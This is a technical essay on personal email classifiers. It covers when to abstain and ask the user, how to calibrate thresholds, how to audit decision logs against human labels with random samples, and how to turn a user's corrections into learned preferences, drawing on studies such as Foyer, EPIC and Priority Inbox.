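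*PaperRouter-Agent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that files research papers in a user's own folders and keeps a record of the suggestions the user has rejected. It can abstain because of the folder as well as the paper being filed. For each candidate folder organised by topic, a language model examines up to five papers already inside and returns "Fit", "No-Fit" or "Abstain". It abstains if the folder contains fewer than three papers, or if they are too mixed to show what belongs there.

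Email folders have the same problem. If Maya creates a folder called "Studio" and moves two messages into it, the classifier has little evidence of what she wants there. The remedy for a small folder is to wait for more examples, whereas a folder with mixed contents may need splitting, so each reason for abstaining should have its own code.

PaperRouter-Agent's interface displays the verdict for every folder, but its algorithm discards both "Abstain" and "No-Fit" verdicts. If no folder fits, it falls back on a classifier that chooses by folder name. In a study with five research students, that classifier's first suggestion recovered 39% of the correct folders on average, compared with 61% for the full agent. Someone who sees only the final suggestion can't tell whether the agent chose the folder after examining it or the suggestion came from the weaker fallback.

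The model doesn't always abstain when it should. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure in which it matched a paper on anomaly detection to a folder with mixed contents, with a confidence of 0.85. A program can count papers reliably, but the model must also judge whether a folder is "too mixed", and it can be wrong. The user study measured the agent as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the abstentions contributed.

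### Thresholds need calibration

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. Most errors are harmless. With a threshold of 0.90, a model that outputs 0.99 when the true probability is 0.97 still makes the right decision. But if it outputs 0.92 when the true probability is 0.80, the classifier files the message at an average cost of 2, when asking the user would have cost 1.

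Some scores aren't probabilities. Robinson describes the score he designed as an indicator of spam, so 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance. During SpamBayes' development, Hooft (2002) argued in *Proposing to remove 4 combining schemes* that a score under 0.95 should ideally mean less than 95% certainty. SpamAssassin includes a script that doesn't need scores to have this property. A developer sets a penalty for each type of error and for each "unsure", and the script finds the two cutoffs with the lowest total penalty on labelled mail. Foyer also uses penalties to choose its threshold.

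DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a language model consistently overstates its chance of being right by 0.10, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.80. They tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the decision, then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

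These errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. For email, it would be sensible to check calibration separately for payments, promotions and personal mail.

The models also differed in how willing they were to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each kind of case, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would abstain on half its decisions. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models would have abstained on more than half even at 100%. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how often Maya gets a question, even if the labels stay the same.

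Stating the costs in the prompt helped only partly. With a cost ratio of 4 to 1, it raised the smaller Qwen model's rate of right choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised the rate to 78.8%, and the same combination brought GPT-5-mini to 87.1%. None of the eight models is a current flagship, so newer ones may do better. It still makes sense to use ordinary code to compare a measured probability with the threshold, since the comparison is only arithmetic.

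### Asking a model how sure it is

Asking a language model for its confidence is the easiest way to get a figure, but evidence from 2026 suggests that this figure is a poor basis for abstention unless someone has tested it on the task. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it reflects how firmly a model holds to an answer more than whether the answer is right. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that interpret medical images, whose average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

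*Pinocchio* (2026) compares stated confidence with a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. On a measure of how well each method picked out its target cases, where 1 is perfect, the separate model scored 0.867 and stated confidence scored 0.576. The paper describes many answers with 100% stated confidence that the separate model rated less than 1% likely to be correct, and all of them were wrong.

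The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are an alternative to its stated confidence. The sales assistant described in *LoMASA* (2026) uses them to decide when to involve a person. But they aren't always better. *Answer or Defer?* notes earlier evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned to human preferences. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the token probabilities were equally concentrated for right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

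Temperature scaling, a common correction, sharpens or softens all the probabilities by an amount fitted to labelled examples. When Li and colleagues applied it to Jev, the probabilities improved on one of three tasks and got worse on the other two. A correction fitted to one user's mail may therefore make the probabilities worse on another's.

A developer can instead choose the threshold directly from labelled examples. Li and colleagues kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the remaining cases to GPT-6 Astra, allowing the combination to be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. When they picked the cheapest threshold that met this limit on about 100 labelled examples, there was a 45% risk of exceeding the limit on new data. They then required a pessimistic estimate, the measured difference minus 1.645 standard errors, to meet the limit too, which reduced the risk to about 5%.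 On one task, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points in the sample but 4.3 under the pessimistic estimate, so the stricter method chose 0.95.

One threshold may not suit every kind of message. Jev stayed within half a point of GPT-6 without help on one set of items, but needed a threshold of 0.8 on another and 0.99 on a third. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes an older proposal to set a separate threshold for each label when the probabilities are unreliable.

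Changing the abstention threshold doesn't help much when a model is confidently wrong. Among verdicts Jev gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong on pairs where the worse answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% on easy pairs. A polished promotion designed to look like an invoice might similarly mislead an email classifier.

### Passing a doubtful message to a stronger model

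Before it asks the user, a classifier can pass an uncertain message to a stronger model. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives a formula for the effect:

change in accuracy = share passed on × (second model's accuracy − first model's accuracy)

With a threshold of 0.9, Li and colleagues sent 23% of items to GPT-6. On those items, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%, so overall accuracy rose by about 1.7 points, to 90.2%. That is about as accurate as using GPT-6 for everything, at a third of the price.

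Passing on more messages doesn't always help. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested chains of up to three models that look for false or unsupported statements. For three types of error, results were best when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of items. For another type, passing on anything made results worse. *System Switch* (2026) reports that choosing the least confident decisions was no better than choosing at random for two game-playing models, even though both were the most accurate of the models without task-specific training.

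A stronger model also doesn't help if it lacks the same information. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found this with a set of factual questions that neither of its two models could answer. A larger model might be able to choose between two close labels, but it can't determine whether an unfamiliar sender is Maya's new client. The system can use the reason code to send that question straight to Maya.

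### Users who approve everything

A common objection to abstention is that people tire of frequent questions and start approving whatever the classifier suggests. The calculations so far assume that Maya always answers correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) removes that assumption for a model that can consult a more capable one. Leaving aside the cost of the model's own remaining work, the threshold becomes

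threshold = reliability of the one asked − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

With Maya's figures, this gives 0.90 if she is always right, 0.80 if she is right 90% of the time and 0.60 if she is right 70% of the time. If she approves every suggestion without reading it, her answers are right exactly as often as the classifier's labels, so each question takes a minute of her time without making the labels more accurate.

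The objection is a good reason to ask users fewer questions, but it doesn't justify filing every doubtful message. The classifier can leave a message in the inbox, which requires no answer, and collect questions that can wait in one list. Similarly, in a message that Hooft quotes, Peters said he wanted probable spam kept out of his inbox until he was ready to review it all at once. Montanaro (2003), in *ham/unsure/spam split*, describes sending all his unsure mail to a separate mailbox and training on every message in it.

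If Maya will accept only three questions a day, the classifier should ask about the emails where an answer would save her the most time. Given how much time errors and questions take her, and assuming her answers are reliable, a question about a label with 0.50 confidence saves 4 minutes on average, while one at 0.85 saves half a minute. The classifier can leave the rest in the inbox and record the daily limit as its reason for not asking about them.

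The log can also show whether Maya is still reading the questions. If the classifier's confidence is well calibrated, roughly 40% of suggestions with a confidence of about 0.6 should be wrong. If Maya approves 98% of them, she has probably stopped checking, or the calibration no longer holds. Asking her to label a few of these messages without seeing the suggestion would help show which is true. Until then, the classifier shouldn't learn from her approvals, because it could be training on its own mistakes.

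## Check the log against labels made by people

Suppose Maya's classifier archived 400 messages in one week, and her log lists a confidence above 0.9 for most of them. Nobody can tell from the log how many of the 400 belonged in her inbox, because each entry records only the classifier's output. Counting her corrections doesn't help much either, since people rarely correct mail they never see. Someone has to read a sample of the messages, decide what should have happened to each one, and compare those decisions with the log.

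### The Foyer study

Lucca checked the log of the inbox agent Foyer against labels made by people, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The study covers one person's inbox, which has mail in Italian and English. Foyer showed a type for every message, such as request, update or newsletter, but nobody had previously counted how often the type was right.

The documentation was misleading about where these types came from. The code showed that Foyer assigned them from a list of keywords as mail arrived, so a message became an "offer" if its subject or opening words contained "price" or "quote". An earlier language model had assigned some of the older types.

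About 39% of the stored types were "other", so a simple random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer types. Lucca therefore sampled each stored type separately, which gave 231 emails in 207 threads. For each email, the study saved the model's input unchanged except for passwords and card numbers, which it removed because a trial export had contained a VPN password in plain text.

A system that learns from examples needs different messages for training and testing. Emails in one thread are often nearly identical, so a classifier can score well on a test message only because it trained on another message from the same thread. When Lucca first assigned messages individually, 11 of 92 threads were split between the training and test sets, and four test emails had a near-duplicate in the training set. The later comparisons kept all of a thread's messages in the same set.

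The owner then reviewed the type and urgency of every email, and whether it needed a reply, needed action within 48 hours, or was noise. The stored type matched the owner's label for only 28% of the emails. Labeling every email an "update", the most common type, would have matched 57%.

The sample deliberately overrepresented the rarer stored types, so the 28% doesn't estimate how often Foyer was right in daily use. Suppose 800 of Maya's 1,000 messages carry the label "other", which is right 20% of the time, and 200 carry the label "payments", which is right 90% of the time. A sample of 50 from each group would give an accuracy of 55%, but the accuracy over all her mail is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 90% = 34%. When Lucca weighted Foyer's results by how common each stored type was in production, accuracy fell to 13%. Another weighting, based on rerunning the keyword list on every email, lowered the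 28% by only 3.5 points. Both weightings are rough, but the stored label's accuracy is low under either one.

The study also found that some questions need information that isn't in the message. The best hosted model correctly inferred the sender's relationship to the owner 60% of the time from the text of one email. Copying the relationship from another email from the same address was right 98.6% of the time, but only 63% of emails had such a match. Matching by domain covered 75% of emails but was right only 89% of the time, partly because the owner, clients and partners all used gmail.com. Similarly, Nimble, another typed decision model, assigned 28% of emails to the right project when it had only the projects' names, and 68% when it had a one-line description of each project.

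### The most accurate classifier missed more mail

Lucca compared the stored type with ten other systems. A logistic regression trained on about 200 of the owner's labels had the highest accuracy on every question, including 79% on type and 90% on noise, and took less than a millisecond per decision. Its lead was small, and at least one hosted model was statistically tied with it on each question.

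Foyer combines the labels to decide whether to draft a reply, create a task, ignore the message or do nothing. Of the 231 emails, 68 needed a reply or a task. The logistic regression ignored 12 of these (18%). Gemma 4 26B, a language model from Google, ignored 3 (4%), but it was less accurate at recognising noise (81%).

Accuracy hides this difference because it counts an ignored client request and an unfiltered newsletter as one error each. The logistic regression left only 4 noise emails in the inbox, while Gemma left 40 and also created 19 tasks that nobody needed. To compare such different mistakes, Lucca gave each kind a price:

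cost = *c* × *m* + *t* + 0.5 × *d* + *n*

Here *m* is the number of emails that needed action but that the system ignored, *t* the number of useless tasks, *d* the number of useless drafts, and *n* the number of noise emails left in the inbox. The weight *c* is the number of useless tasks the owner would accept to avoid one missed email. The table uses *c* = 10.

| System | Missed (*m*) | Useless tasks (*t*) | Useless drafts (*d*) | Noise left (*n*) | Cost |
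|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 129.5 |
| Logistic regression, threshold chosen for cost | 7 | 3 | 7 | 33 | 109.5 |
| Jev | 3 | 17 | 23 | 43 | 101.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 99.5 |

For the first row, the calculation is 10 × 12 + 2 + 0.5 × 7 + 4 = 129.5, and missed emails account for 120 of that. Leftover noise also needs a weight, because otherwise a classifier that ignores almost nothing would score too well.

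The second row shows the same model with a different threshold for ignoring a message. Lucca picked the threshold with the lowest penalty on the training emails and then applied it to the other emails. This threshold cut the missed emails from 12 to 7 but raised the leftover noise from 4 to 33. The method needs only a sensible ranking of the messages, while Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. That matters here because the logistic regression's confidence in its type labels averaged 0.32, although 79% of them were right.

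The system with the lowest loss depends on *c*. The original logistic regression has a loss of 12*c* + 9.5 and Gemma has a loss of 3*c* + 69.5, so Gemma does better when *c* is above about 6.7. The new threshold changes the logistic regression's loss to 7*c* + 39.5, and Gemma then does better only when *c* is above 7.5. Both of these values of *c* are very uncertain because only 68 emails needed action. At *c* = 10, the 95% interval for the difference in loss between Gemma and the logistic regression with the new threshold runs from 57 in favour of the logistic regression to 81 in favour of Gemma.

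An earlier version of the preprint reported 4 missed emails instead of 7, and found the adjusted classifier cheapest at every price. Lucca had calculated the threshold on copies of the emails that were cut off after 700 characters instead of 1,500. He corrected the result after public reviews. Comparing hashes of the two inputs would have revealed the mismatch.

The threshold also cut missed emails from 28 of 120 to 13 on a larger set with 491 more emails. About half of the added emails were chosen because models disagreed about them or had labelled them as offers or spam. The set is therefore a stress test, and its error rates don't apply to ordinary mail.

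### Conflicting outputs

The penalties so far are for the policy in which "noise" overrides the other labels. Lucca also calculated them for the two other policies, adding 0.5 each time the owner sees a conflict.

| System | Noise overrides | Reply or task overrides | Owner sees the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 missed, cost 129.5 | 9 missed, cost 103.5 | 9 missed, cost 104 |
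| Logistic regression, threshold chosen for cost | 7 missed, cost 109.5 | 4 missed, cost 81.5 | 4 missed, cost 82.5 |
| Jev | 3 missed, cost 101.5 | 3 missed, cost 105.5 | 3 missed, cost 105.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3 missed, cost 99.5 | 3 missed, cost 103 | 3 missed, cost 102.5 |

The logistic regression missed 12 emails. For three of them, it had correctly predicted a reply or a task, but the policy discarded the prediction. Jev and Gemma made no such mistakes, so for them the new policies only added useless work. A developer can run this comparison on old decision records if they include every output and not just the final action.

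### Whose label counts as the truth

All these figures treat the owner's labels as correct. As a check, two other people labelled 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. Lucca measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The two annotators' agreement with the owner had kappas of 0.81 and 0.86 on message type, but only 0.15 and 0.05 on whether a message needed a reply. The owner had marked 18 of the 60 emails as needing a reply, and each annotator marked 5. With those proportions, two people answering at random would agree on 40 emails, and a kappa of 0.15 corresponds to agreement on 43.

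Lucca concludes that "needs a reply" depends more on the owner's standard for what deserves an answer than on the text. An annotator can't know, for example, that Maya always thanks one client for paying. When the study treated the annotators' labels as correct instead, the logistic regression no longer ranked first on urgency, replies, tasks and noise. Part of its lead had come from learning the owner's habits. A personal classifier should learn those, but its accuracy is then weak evidence of how it would do in another inbox.

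People disagree about spam, too. In *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Chang, Yih and McCann (2008) looked for groups of near-identical emails among 2.7 million that Hotmail users had labelled. About a quarter of the emails in these groups were in ones that between 20% and 80% of recipients labelled as spam. A filter that gives every copy the same label will be wrong for many of these recipients.

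Even when the label is a matter of personal preference, the owner can make mistakes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites error rates of 3% to 7% for people sorting spam from wanted mail. One of its sources is a website, described in *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), where the public voted on 92,189 emails that researchers had already labelled. Voters found some errors in the researchers' labels, but many also took a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one. Graham-Cumming expected people to get about 2% wrong, but Cormack and Kołcz later put the figure for these votes at 6.7%.

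Such errors can outnumber the classifier's own. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have one between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how often its errors coincide with those in the labels. Maya's classifier probably has a higher error rate than 0.5%, so the distortion would be proportionally smaller. Showing her a few messages again after some weeks would give a rough idea of how consistently she labels them.

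Another weakness of Foyer's labels is that the owner didn't make them from scratch. In the first round, two models proposed a type and urgency for each email, and the owner kept 110 of 115 proposed types. The proposals may have been good, or the owner may have accepted them too readily.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strong this effect can be. Their 410 paid annotators mainly marked themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels that people had made independently, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster.

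These annotators were labeling other people's text in an ambiguous task, and Maya knows her own mail better. The blind annotators' high agreement on type also suggests that the proposals did little damage to Foyer's type labels. Still, the classifier's answer is easy to hide, and an audit that displays it may mostly measure how willing the user is to agree.

### A small regular audit

A single study soon goes out of date. Foyer was rebuilt after the second round of labelling, and the new version ignored 63 of its first 129 emails as noise. The error rates measured before the rebuild don't apply to those 63.

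Hotmail's Feedback Loop, which supplied the data for Chang and colleagues, shows how to collect labels continuously. It polled more than 200,000 volunteers daily, asking each whether a randomly chosen message addressed to them was spam. The message could be bound for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion. No one got more than one request a day.

Lawyers have a similar problem when software searches millions of documents for evidence and discards the rest. The law firm Hunton describes a ruling in which a US court approved an "elusion test", which checks a random sample of the discarded documents for relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend mixing that sample with documents the software kept, and not telling the reviewer which are which. The same approach works for Maya's mail:

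1. Each week, the program draws 20 messages at random from all those the classifier archived, whichever source made the decision. It adds 10 that the classifier left in the inbox.
2. It shuffles them and shows Maya the full messages without their labels, folders or explanations.
3. For each one, it asks "Did you need to see this?" and accepts "can't tell" as an answer.
4. It saves her answer with the decision's identifier, and only then shows her what the classifier did.
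5. For every needed message in the archive, it restores the message and looks up the source, evidence and versions in the decision record.

The question is about the action because an audit of labels would have passed Maya's failed-payment notice.

The messages from the inbox also help in estimating how much of the mail Maya needs was archived. Suppose she needs 10 of the messages that arrive in a week, and the classifier archives 4 of them along with 396 she doesn't need. Only 1% of the archived messages were archived wrongly, but she has lost 40% of the ones she needed. Grossman and Cormack give an extreme case, in which 1% of the documents are relevant and the software discards everything. Its accuracy is 99%, and only 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, but it has found none of the relevant documents.

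### How many messages to check

If Maya finds no errors in a sample, the true error rate can still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* messages would contain no errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 messages, or three weeks of audits, this gives 4.9%. The "rule of three", a common shortcut for samples of more than 30, divides 3 by the sample size, which gives 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule for drug trials. If the classifier archives 400 messages a week, an error rate just under 5% would still mean almost 20 lost messages every week. A single error among the 60 raises the upper limit to about 7.7%.

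The table shows the chance that an audit finds at least one error, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True error rate | 20 messages (1 week) | 60 messages (3 weeks) | 240 messages (12 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 91% |

One week without errors is poor evidence that the classifier is working, since it would happen 36% of the time even with a 5% error rate. Combining results from several weeks gives better evidence, as long as the classifier hasn't changed much over that time.

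Measuring the rate precisely takes far more messages than noticing a problem. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, works this out for a true rate of 5%. It takes 312 cases to bring the expected upper limit down to 7.5%, and 1,564 to bring it down to 6%. At 20 messages a week, Maya would need about four months for the first and a year and a half for the second. For legal searches, Grossman and Cormack suggest 1,600 discarded documents. If none of them is relevant, at most 0.23% of the discarded documents are likely to be. (The rule of three would give 0.19%, because it calculates only an upper limit, while their interval has two ends.)

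A random audit is also slow to find a rare fault. If rule 14 wrongly archives one payment notice a week among 400 messages, a sample of 20 has a 5% chance of including it. Maya should also check the first few decisions of every new rule, which she can find easily using the source field. Grossman and Cormack recommend searching the discarded documents for likely misses, so Maya could search her archive for "declined" or "payment failed". She should fix the errors she finds in these targeted checks but leave them out of the estimated error rate, because she didn't choose the messages at random.

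A model's own labels can be a poor guide to finding rare types of email. Lucca checked all 118 emails in one pool that Nimble or Gemma had labelled as offers or spam, hoping to find more examples of these rare types. Only 10 were offers or spam.

### What an overseer can establish

Someone other than Maya may have to judge the classifier, such as the administrator of a company that gives it to its staff. The administrator can first compare the number of messages delivered with the number of decision records in the log, which requires no labels. If the mail server delivered 500 messages and the log holds 480 decision records, the classifier or something else handled 20 messages without recording a decision, and any error rate calculated from the log leaves them out.

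With a complete log and regular audits, the administrator can calculate an upper bound on the share of archived mail that users needed, identify which source caused each known error, and find the other messages that source affected. If the log includes every output and its score, the administrator can also calculate what errors a different threshold or conflict policy would have caused.

The administrator still needs the users' own judgement, though. Foyer's annotators could identify the type of a message about as well as its owner, so an outsider could audit those labels. But they did little better than chance at predicting which messages the owner thought needed a reply, so those labels have to come from the recipient. The value of *c* also has to come from the user, since employees may differ in how many useless tasks they would dismiss to avoid missing an email.

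The log also can't cover mail that never reached the classifier. Hotmail's random sample left out messages that the service deleted immediately, such as mail from known spammers, and Maya's provider may block mail in the same way. If the provider blocked a client's message by mistake, no audit of her log or archive would find it.

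## Turn a correction into a learned preference

When Maya archived the three promotions, her classifier inferred rule 14 from those actions. The rule is only a guess about what she wants done with future mail, so the audit trail needs to record it separately from the actions. If the guess is wrong, a developer can then discard the rule, keep the record of what she did and infer a better rule from it.

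### What to record about a correction

The table shows a record for the third promotion, which Maya archived on 11 September.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 8160 | Which message did she correct, and what had settled the decision? |
| Label, before and after | Promotions, unchanged | Did she disagree with the label? |
| Action, before and after | Left in inbox, then archived | Did she disagree with the action? |
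| Time | 11 September 2026, 08:52 | Which version of the classifier did she correct? |
| Person or program | Maya | Was this her own choice? |
| Where | Mail app on her phone | Could an accidental swipe explain it? |
| Single or bulk | Single | Did she consider this message individually? |
| Opened first | No | Had she simply finished with it? |
| Undone later | No | Does the correction still stand? |
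| Reason given | None | Which feature of the message mattered to her? |

The label and the action need separate rows because Maya changed only the action. She kept the label "promotions", which suggests that her preference is about promotions. If the record contained only "archived mail from the billing platform", the classifier could easily learn a preference about the sender instead.

Other programs can also move mail. If Maya's phone app has its own filter for newsletters, its moves may look like hers on the mail server, and the classifier would then learn the filter's rules as if they were her preferences.

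The records of a bulk action need a shared identifier. At the end of the month, Maya might archive 180 old messages at once to clear her inbox, without judging each one individually. The shared identifier lets the classifier count the action once or ignore it.

It also helps to wait before learning from a correction, in case the user undoes it. Priority Inbox waited a minimum time, less than 24 hours, before counting a user's reaction to a message. Aberdeen and colleagues chose this delay to give people time to react to new mail, but a similar delay would also give them time to undo a mistaken swipe. If Maya reverses a correction after the classifier has learned from it, the record should link to the reversal so that the classifier can undo what it learned.

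Even a complete record leaves some doubt, because people archive messages for many reasons and leave many mistakes uncorrected.

### Seven rules that fit the same three messages

Suppose the billing platform sent Maya 16 messages in the past 90 days, of which three were the promotions and 13 were payment notices. The table lists seven rules the classifier could derive from her corrections.

| Archive… | Matches in 90 days | Other messages it would have archived |
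|---|---|---|
| These three messages only | 3 | None |
| Promotions from this sender | 3 | None |
| Mail from this sender with "upgrade" in the subject | 3 | None |
| Any mail with "upgrade" in the subject | 7 | 4 messages from clients about website upgrades |
| Everything from this address | 16 | 13 payment notices |
| Everything from this domain | 16 | The same 13 notices |
| Promotions from any sender | 210 | 207 promotions from other companies |

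All seven rules archive the three promotions, so the corrections alone can't show which rule is right. The mail Maya didn't archive helps more. She archived all three promotions but none of the 13 payment notices, so a rule that archives everything from the address would have matched her choices on only 19% of the platform's messages.

This comparison eliminates the broader rules but doesn't distinguish between the three narrow ones, which differ only on future mail. The first wouldn't affect the next promotion. A rule that requires the word "upgrade" would miss a promotion headed "Save 20% on an annual plan". A rule for promotions from this sender would catch it, but would also archive a payment notice if the model mislabelled it as a promotion. The address and domain rules also match the same messages today, and will differ only if the platform starts sending from a second address.

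Three messages are weak evidence even for a narrow rule. Maya archived three out of three promotions from the platform, but she could still want to keep up to 63% of the platform's promotions, by the same formula used for an audit that finds no errors.

The classifier can also ask the user why she made a correction. *EPIC* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2011) describes a priority inbox that IBM researchers built for the company's Lotus Notes mail program. When users changed a message's priority, they could choose the sender or the subject as the reason from a menu. To test the system, 11 employees labelled 2,064 of their old messages as high or low priority and gave a reason for each. For low-priority mail, the reason was the sender alone in 21% of cases, the subject alone in 44% and both in 36%. A classifier that always attributed low priority to the sender alone would have been right about the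 reason for only about one in five of these messages. The categories were crude, though, because anyone who objected to the body of a message still had to choose "subject" or "sender".

EPIC applied the stated reason to later mail. If an employee had marked a message as low priority because of its sender, EPIC also marked the next message from exactly that address as low priority. For a reason based on the subject, part of the subject line had to match. Messages without a match went to a combination of two classifiers, one trained on everyone's labels and one on the employee's own. This combination was at most 74.7% accurate alone, and 81.3% accurate with the stated reasons.

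That is a large improvement for one extra click, but its size is hard to explain. Only about 10% of the test messages matched an earlier one. For those matches to add 6.6 points, the combined classifiers must have misclassified about two thirds of the matching messages, even though they were right about three quarters of the time overall.

### What people add when they can explain a correction

People will often give more detail than a menu allows. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave 13 students printed emails from an Enron employee, each with the folder a program had chosen and an explanation of that choice. The students could write any suggestions for improving the program on the printouts. The set contained 122 emails in four folders, and the students made 331 suggestions.

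| Type of suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| Use different words as evidence | 53% |
| Give a word more or less importance | 12% |
| Read the text differently, for example by recognising web addresses | 10% |
| Treat words as a combination, such as a first and last name | 5% |
| Use relationships, such as a reply belonging with the original message | 4% |
| Other | 16% |

About half of these suggestions seemed usable with the two learning methods in the study. The rest needed abilities the program lacked, such as knowing who Enron's chairman was. The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program on 28% of emails, and on 6% the program was right.

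Stumpf and colleagues then tested two ways to learn from the suggestions about words, using a naive Bayes classifier and two of the folders. They trained the classifier on 50 emails plus the students' feedback and tested it on 371 other emails.

The first method turned the suggestions into constraints. The classifier had to ignore any word a student had rejected and treat a recommended word as evidence for the chosen folder. Accuracy was about 5 points lower than when the classifier learned only from the students' corrected folders. Many students had recommended obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder. Other constraints forced its weights away from better values.

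The second method used the recommended words to label more emails. For each unlabelled email, the program counted how many of a folder's recommended words appeared in it and multiplied this count by the classifier's confidence in that folder. It then added to the training set the ten emails for which one folder scored most clearly above the others. When the feedback was on explanations that listed keywords, this method improved the results for 11 of the 13 students and raised the average accuracy from about 64% to 77%. But the test set was unbalanced. Of the 371 emails, 283 belonged in the Personal folder, so a program that put everything there would have scored 76%.

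*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a larger experiment that compared explanations with plain labels. It used EluciDebug, a program that looked like a mail client and sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball". The program started with five labelled messages on each topic and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and 77 people spent 30 minutes trying to make it as accurate as possible. Of these, 37 could only label messages. The other 40 could also see which words the program used and add, remove or adjust them.

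| | Labels only | Labels and words |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on all words, using labels only | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could edit the words got a better classifier from about a quarter as many labels. Their classifiers also ended up using more words, about 36 compared with ten for the other group. However, the researchers' tests had found no gain from using 50 automatically chosen words instead of ten.

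The analysis in the third row left out all the feedback about words, so it compared 182 labels with 47. The apparent advantage of plain labels there shows that labels are enough for someone willing to provide plenty of them. Most people correct very few messages, so a reason is likely to be more useful than another label.

A reason the user gives can lose its influence as more mail arrives. In EluciDebug, making a word more important added imaginary occurrences of that word to the topic's count. Suppose "declined" had appeared 5 times in Maya's payments category when she made it more important, and the program added 10 imaginary occurrences. Once the word had appeared 50 times, those 10 would hardly matter. EluciDebug therefore increased the imaginary count in proportion, to 100 in this example, so that later labels couldn't dilute the user's instruction.

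### Four ways to store the preference

A classifier can store what it learned from Maya's three corrections in several forms, and the form affects which later messages change.

| Form | What it might store | Later mail it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender rule | "Archive mail from this address" | Everything from the address | Delete the rule |
| Weight update | Lower weights for the address, "upgrade" and the messages' other features | Any message that shares a feature | Retrain without the corrections |
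| Stored examples | The three promotions, marked "archived by Maya" | Messages similar enough to retrieve them | Delete the examples |
| Written note | "Maya doesn't need marketing from her billing platform" | Whatever the language model thinks the note covers | Edit or delete the note |

A sender rule is the easiest to inspect, because anyone can read it and list the messages it matches. It is easy to make safer by adding a second condition, such as requiring the label "promotions". Foyer's results showed that matching the exact address is more reliable than matching the domain. Deleting the rule stops it immediately, but the program still has to restore the messages already archived under it.

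### How Priority Inbox changed its weights

Priority Inbox converted the sum of a message's shared and personal weights into a probability *p* that the user would act on the message. It held the shared weights fixed when it updated a user's personal weights, so the personal weights stored only how that user differed from everyone else.

After each message, the system calculated an error *e*. This was 1 − *p* if the user did something that indicated importance, such as opening the message or replying, and −*p* if not. It then changed the personal weight of each feature:

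*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ × sgn(*e*) × max(|*e*| − ε, 0) / (‖*f*‖² + 1/(2*C*))

sgn(*e*), which is +1 or −1, sets the direction of the change. The tolerance ε prevents small errors from changing anything. ‖*f*‖² is the sum of the squared features, which for yes-or-no features is the number present in the message. *C* controls how strongly the system reacts to one message, and Google set it higher for manual corrections and for new users.

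Suppose a message has three yes-or-no features and the system gives it a 0.20 probability of being important, but Maya marks it as important. The error is 0.80, and subtracting a tolerance of 0.1 leaves 0.70. The table shows the result for two illustrative values of *C*, a low one for an ordinary action such as opening a message and a high one for a manual correction.

| | *C* = 0.1 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
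| Divisor, 3 + 1/(2*C*) | 8 | 3.05 |
| Increase in each of the three weights | 0.0875 | 0.2295 |
| Total score (previously −1.386) | −1.124 | −0.698 |
| New probability | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Identical updates needed to pass 0.5 | 7 | 3 |

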